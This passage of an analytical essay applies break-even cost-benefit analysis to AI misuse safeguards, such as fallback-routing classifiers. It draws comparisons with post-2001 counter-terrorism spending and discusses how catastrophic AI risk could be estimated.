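An AI company could offer randomly chosen users credits of different sizes to accept stricter safeguards for a month, instead of asking them hypothetical questions. The share who accepted each amount would show how much compensation people want, although users who expected few blocks would be the most likely to accept.

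Borrowing a value from an earlier study costs less than running a new one, but the Office of Management and Budget advises doing so only when the people, the size of the change and the available substitutes are similar. An estimate from casual users with a good fallback model would be a poor guide to what biologists lose when the fallback is much worse. The office also says it would be inappropriate to try to capture the full value of human dignity through willingness to pay, so an analyst should report condescending refusals separately from the total.

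### Break-even for a whole programme

Nobody knows how much catastrophic risk a company's safeguards remove, but it is possible to calculate how much they would have to remove. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in expected harm at which a measure is worth its burden:

break-even risk reduction = yearly burden / expected yearly loss

The expected yearly loss is the chance of a disaster in a year without the safeguards, multiplied by its cost. In an invented case, a service has 100 million sessions a month and 5% of them fall back to a weaker model, roughly the ceiling Anthropic gave for Fable at launch. If each fallback costs the user 20 cents, the burden is

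100 million × 0.05 × $0.20 × 12 = $12 million a year

If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The safeguards are worth their burden if they reduce that expected loss by at least 1.2%.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected yearly loss | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 1.2% |
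| 0.01% | $100 million | 12% |
| 0.001% | $10 million | 120% |

A safeguard can't remove more than 100% of a risk, so even perfect protection fails the test if the chance is below about 1.2 in 100,000 a year. If a fallback costs $5 instead of 20 cents, the burden rises to $300 million a year, and the break-even reduction at a 0.1% chance rises to 30%.

The Office of Management and Budget suggests the same approach for catastrophes whose costs analysts can estimate better than their probability. When two numbers are unknown, it recommends showing every combination that would break even. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. The pollution also causes 100,000 people an average of two sick days a year. The rule would make up the remaining $10 million by preventing all 200,000 sick days if each is worth $50, or half of them if each is worth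 $100.

A programme can pass this test and still be too broad. Suppose a narrow classifier sends 1% of sessions to the fallback, costs users $2.4 million a year and cuts a $1 billion expected loss by 50%. A broad one sends 5%, costs $12 million and cuts the loss by 50.5%. Both easily pass when compared with no safeguard. But the broad classifier adds $9.6 million of burden for $5 million of extra protection, so the narrow one is better.

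The US government rescinded the 2023 guide in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) explains that the 2023 changes, which included a lower discount rate for future benefits, had generally made analyses more favourable to regulation. A lower rate gives much more weight to distant disasters. A loss of $1 trillion in 50 years counts as $228 billion today at 3% a year and $372 billion at 2%.

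The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes a further retreat from comparing costs with benefits. An October 2025 memo dropped the analysis requirement when agencies repeal rules they consider "facially unlawful". Another policy effectively judges new rules by their costs and cost savings, so an AI rule would get no credit for disasters it prevented. Unlike companies' own safeguards, federal rules on advanced AI can be subject to a full comparison of costs and benefits, and *Could Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis Stop Frontier AI* examines whether that could cause them to fail.

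### Counter-terrorism spending after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied break-even analysis to the rise in US spending on domestic security after September 11, 2001. John Mueller is a political scientist, not the author of the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act. They put the increase at $75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending cut it by a further 45 percentage points. The number of attacks a year that would justify the spending is then

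$75 billion / (loss per attack × 0.45)

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Small bomb, as in the failed Times Square attack of 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.83 |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | 0.033, or one every 30 years |

They conclude that the spending was far too high. Their headline claim is that it would have to stop 1,667 small attacks a year to be worth its cost, but their own formula gives 750. At $100 million each, stopping 750 attacks would save $75 billion. The 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed without either the old or the new measures. The old measures alone would reduce that to 833, and the new spending would then stop 750 of those.

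Even with this correction, small attacks were far too rare to justify the spending. The correction matters more for the nuclear case, where it lowers the break-even chance of an attack under the old measures from 3.3% a year to 1.7%.

Mueller and Stewart also test each type of attack separately, although the same spending protects against all of them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that analysts can add expected losses even when the events are connected, as long as they count no loss twice. Suppose that under the old measures the expected yearly loss were $5 billion from small attacks, $10 billion from attacks like September 11 and $70 billion from a nuclear bomb, and that the $75 billion in new spending would remove 90% of each. No single type of attack would justify the spending, but the total saving would be $76.5 billion.

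They reasonably reply that anyone who relies on the nuclear case should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism rather than on protecting everything. Similarly, an AI company that mainly fears an engineered pandemic has a reason to burden virologists but not network administrators.

### Blocked defenders and other corrections

Safeguards can cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that at least 500 more people died on the roads each year because airport delays and costs led travelers to drive instead of fly. Attacks by Muslim extremists outside war zones killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide. Airport security may have prevented more deaths than it caused, but the road deaths belong in the calculation. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* lists another omitted burden, the delays to passengers whom the no-fly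 list wrongly identified.

For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is damage that defenders would have prevented if the model had helped them:

break-even risk reduction = (burden + harm from blocked defence) / expected yearly loss

If blocked security work leads to $88 million of extra damage a year, the break-even reduction in the worked case rises from 1.2% to 10%. If *C* already includes that damage, adding it again would count it twice.

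Attackers may also switch tools. If the safeguards stop 40% of attacks, but 95% of the attackers they stop do the same damage another way, the real reduction in risk is 2%. If 98% switch successfully, the reduction is 0.8%, and the programme fails. There is too little evidence on switching to open-weight models to estimate the actual percentage.

But a new method of attack doesn't prove that a security measure made attackers switch. A former US security official argued that terrorists turned to shoe bombs because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors. Mueller and Stewart reply that few of the stronger doors were in place when the shoe bomber acted in late 2001, and that the doors were never a defence against bombs.

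Switching can make a safeguard worse over time even if the software stays the same. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of AI in academic publishing, warns that sophisticated people may adapt to a control while ordinary users still face false positives. If that happened with misuse classifiers, the protection would shrink each year without any reduction in the burden on legitimate users.

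An average can also hide how unevenly the burden falls. The $12 million burden in the worked case would average 60 cents each across 20 million users. But if 1% of the fallbacks affect specialists who lose $50 each time, the total rises to about $42 million, and the specialists bear more than 70% of it. The programme still passes at a 0.1% chance of disaster, because it only has to reduce that chance by 4.2% of its value to break even. Passing doesn't make the distribution fair, and the company might achieve the same protection at lower cost by giving those specialists verified access.

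The last correction favours caution, because a company can loosen a safeguard later but can't undo a disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous and that, if it is, a year without safeguards carries a 0.06% chance of a trillion-dollar loss. The expected loss is $6 million, so safeguards costing $12 million for that year fail the test even if they work perfectly.

Now suppose that one month of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The company could keep the safeguards on for that month and remove them if the model turned out to be safe. The month costs $1 million, and the 1% chance of needing the safeguards for the other 11 months adds $110,000. The expected burden is therefore $1.11 million, well below the $6 million in harm that the safeguards prevent.

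This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to launch Fable with a broad biology classifier and narrow it later, if the company learned something in the meantime. It is less convincing for laws, because governments often fail to loosen them, as with the US threshold for reporting cash transactions. Some burdens are also permanent, such as the closure of a small firm.

### Estimating how much risk AI safeguards remove

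Recent research on AI risk offers ways to estimate some of the missing numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate the effect of its safeguards. The developer records how much effort testers need to get past them, then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage. The developer can update the estimate after release as new threats appear.

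The work by Clymer and colleagues comes closest to measuring the risk reduction that a break-even test needs. Its weak point is inferring how many attackers are deterred from how much effort an attack takes. Hired testers can show that an attack takes three weeks, but not how many real attackers would give up after one week. Clymer and colleagues also set out to show that the remaining risk is low, but a safeguard can achieve that while blocking far more innocent users than necessary.

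The chance of a disaster is harder to estimate. For terrorism, Mueller and Stewart used insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which they take to imply a yearly chance of attack of less than 1 in 30,000. But if a typical attack destroyed only a tenth of the property's value, the same premium would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Government support for insurers also helped keep premiums down, which would make the estimate too low.

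Insurers have no record of claims from AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes giving underwriters detailed stories of possible disasters and having them estimate the probabilities and losses. It suggests that underwriters might improve with practice and that their estimates could inform cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation. But practice improves forecasts mainly when people find out whether they were right, and underwriters will rarely find out with catastrophes. The estimates may be more useful for ranking dangers than for setting a break-even point.

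### Whether catastrophic risks defeat the test

Supporters of quantified tests disagree about what the tests show. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't want democratic governments to rely on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Leaving out that value also helps to limit *L*.

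The economist Charles Jones similarly told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1% risk from AI is enough to justify economically large measures. He bases this on the value that governments place on preventing deaths. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population.

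The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises Jones's result as spending 1% to 8% of US GDP a year, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. The dollar range seems to contain a mistake, since 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. In any case, such figures estimate what effective prevention would be worth, but don't show whether a particular classifier or licence rule provides it.

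The legal scholar John McGinnis also weighs costs and benefits, but he sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. A break-even calculation can help explain such disagreements. If regulation costs $300 billion a year in lost progress and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the regulation has to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points. Someone who thinks the yearly chance without regulation is 0.1% should reject the regulation, while someone who thinks it is 1% should accept it if it removes at least 30% of the risk.

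Critics of the test argue that the expected loss may have no stable value. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models AI catastrophe as crossing a critical point, beyond which losses may grow without limit under certain assumptions.

Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and each loss ten times larger is one-fifth as likely. The $1 trillion loss adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, the $10 trillion loss adds $2 billion and the $100 trillion loss adds $4 billion, for a total of $7 billion. Three more steps bring the total to $63 billion, and it keeps growing with every further step. The break-even reduction therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes, and there is no data on disasters that large.

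Mueller and Stewart reply that when a huge loss is multiplied by a tiny probability, the difficulty lies in using the result to make decisions, not in the method itself. They also quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that worst-case thinking can support either side of a question. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power and collapse. Similarly, an AI model might help someone start a pandemic, but blocking the model might stop a researcher from ending one. If both losses are unlimited, comparing them can't show which choice is better.

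*R-BED* recommends estimating expected loss and also running a stress test. The analyst describes a severe but plausible scenario, without assigning it a probability, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. A company still needs this test when its expected loss is low. But a stress test can't determine how much burden is acceptable, because it doesn't measure how likely the scenario is.

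*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI. It challenges critics of precaution who cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein himself accepts "a large margin of safety" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can put a probability on it. He then asks regulators to find the cheapest way to reach their goal, but doesn't require them to prove that the benefits exceed the costs.

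That approach still requires measuring the burden. If two classifiers stop the same attacks, but one sends 5% of sessions to a weaker model and the other sends 1%, the company should choose the second even if it has no idea how likely a catastrophe is. But someone has to decide how much protection is enough, and without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, that decision rests on judgement.

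The amount of proof needed can also depend on the type of rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules preventing companies from deploying certain models in certain ways need careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas process rules, such as a duty to register large models, often have little downside. The European Commission's savings forecast supports this for registration, since the Commission expected almost no savings from requiring fewer systems to register. The argument doesn't extend to every process rule, because the largest saving in the same forecast came from dropping the duty to train staff.
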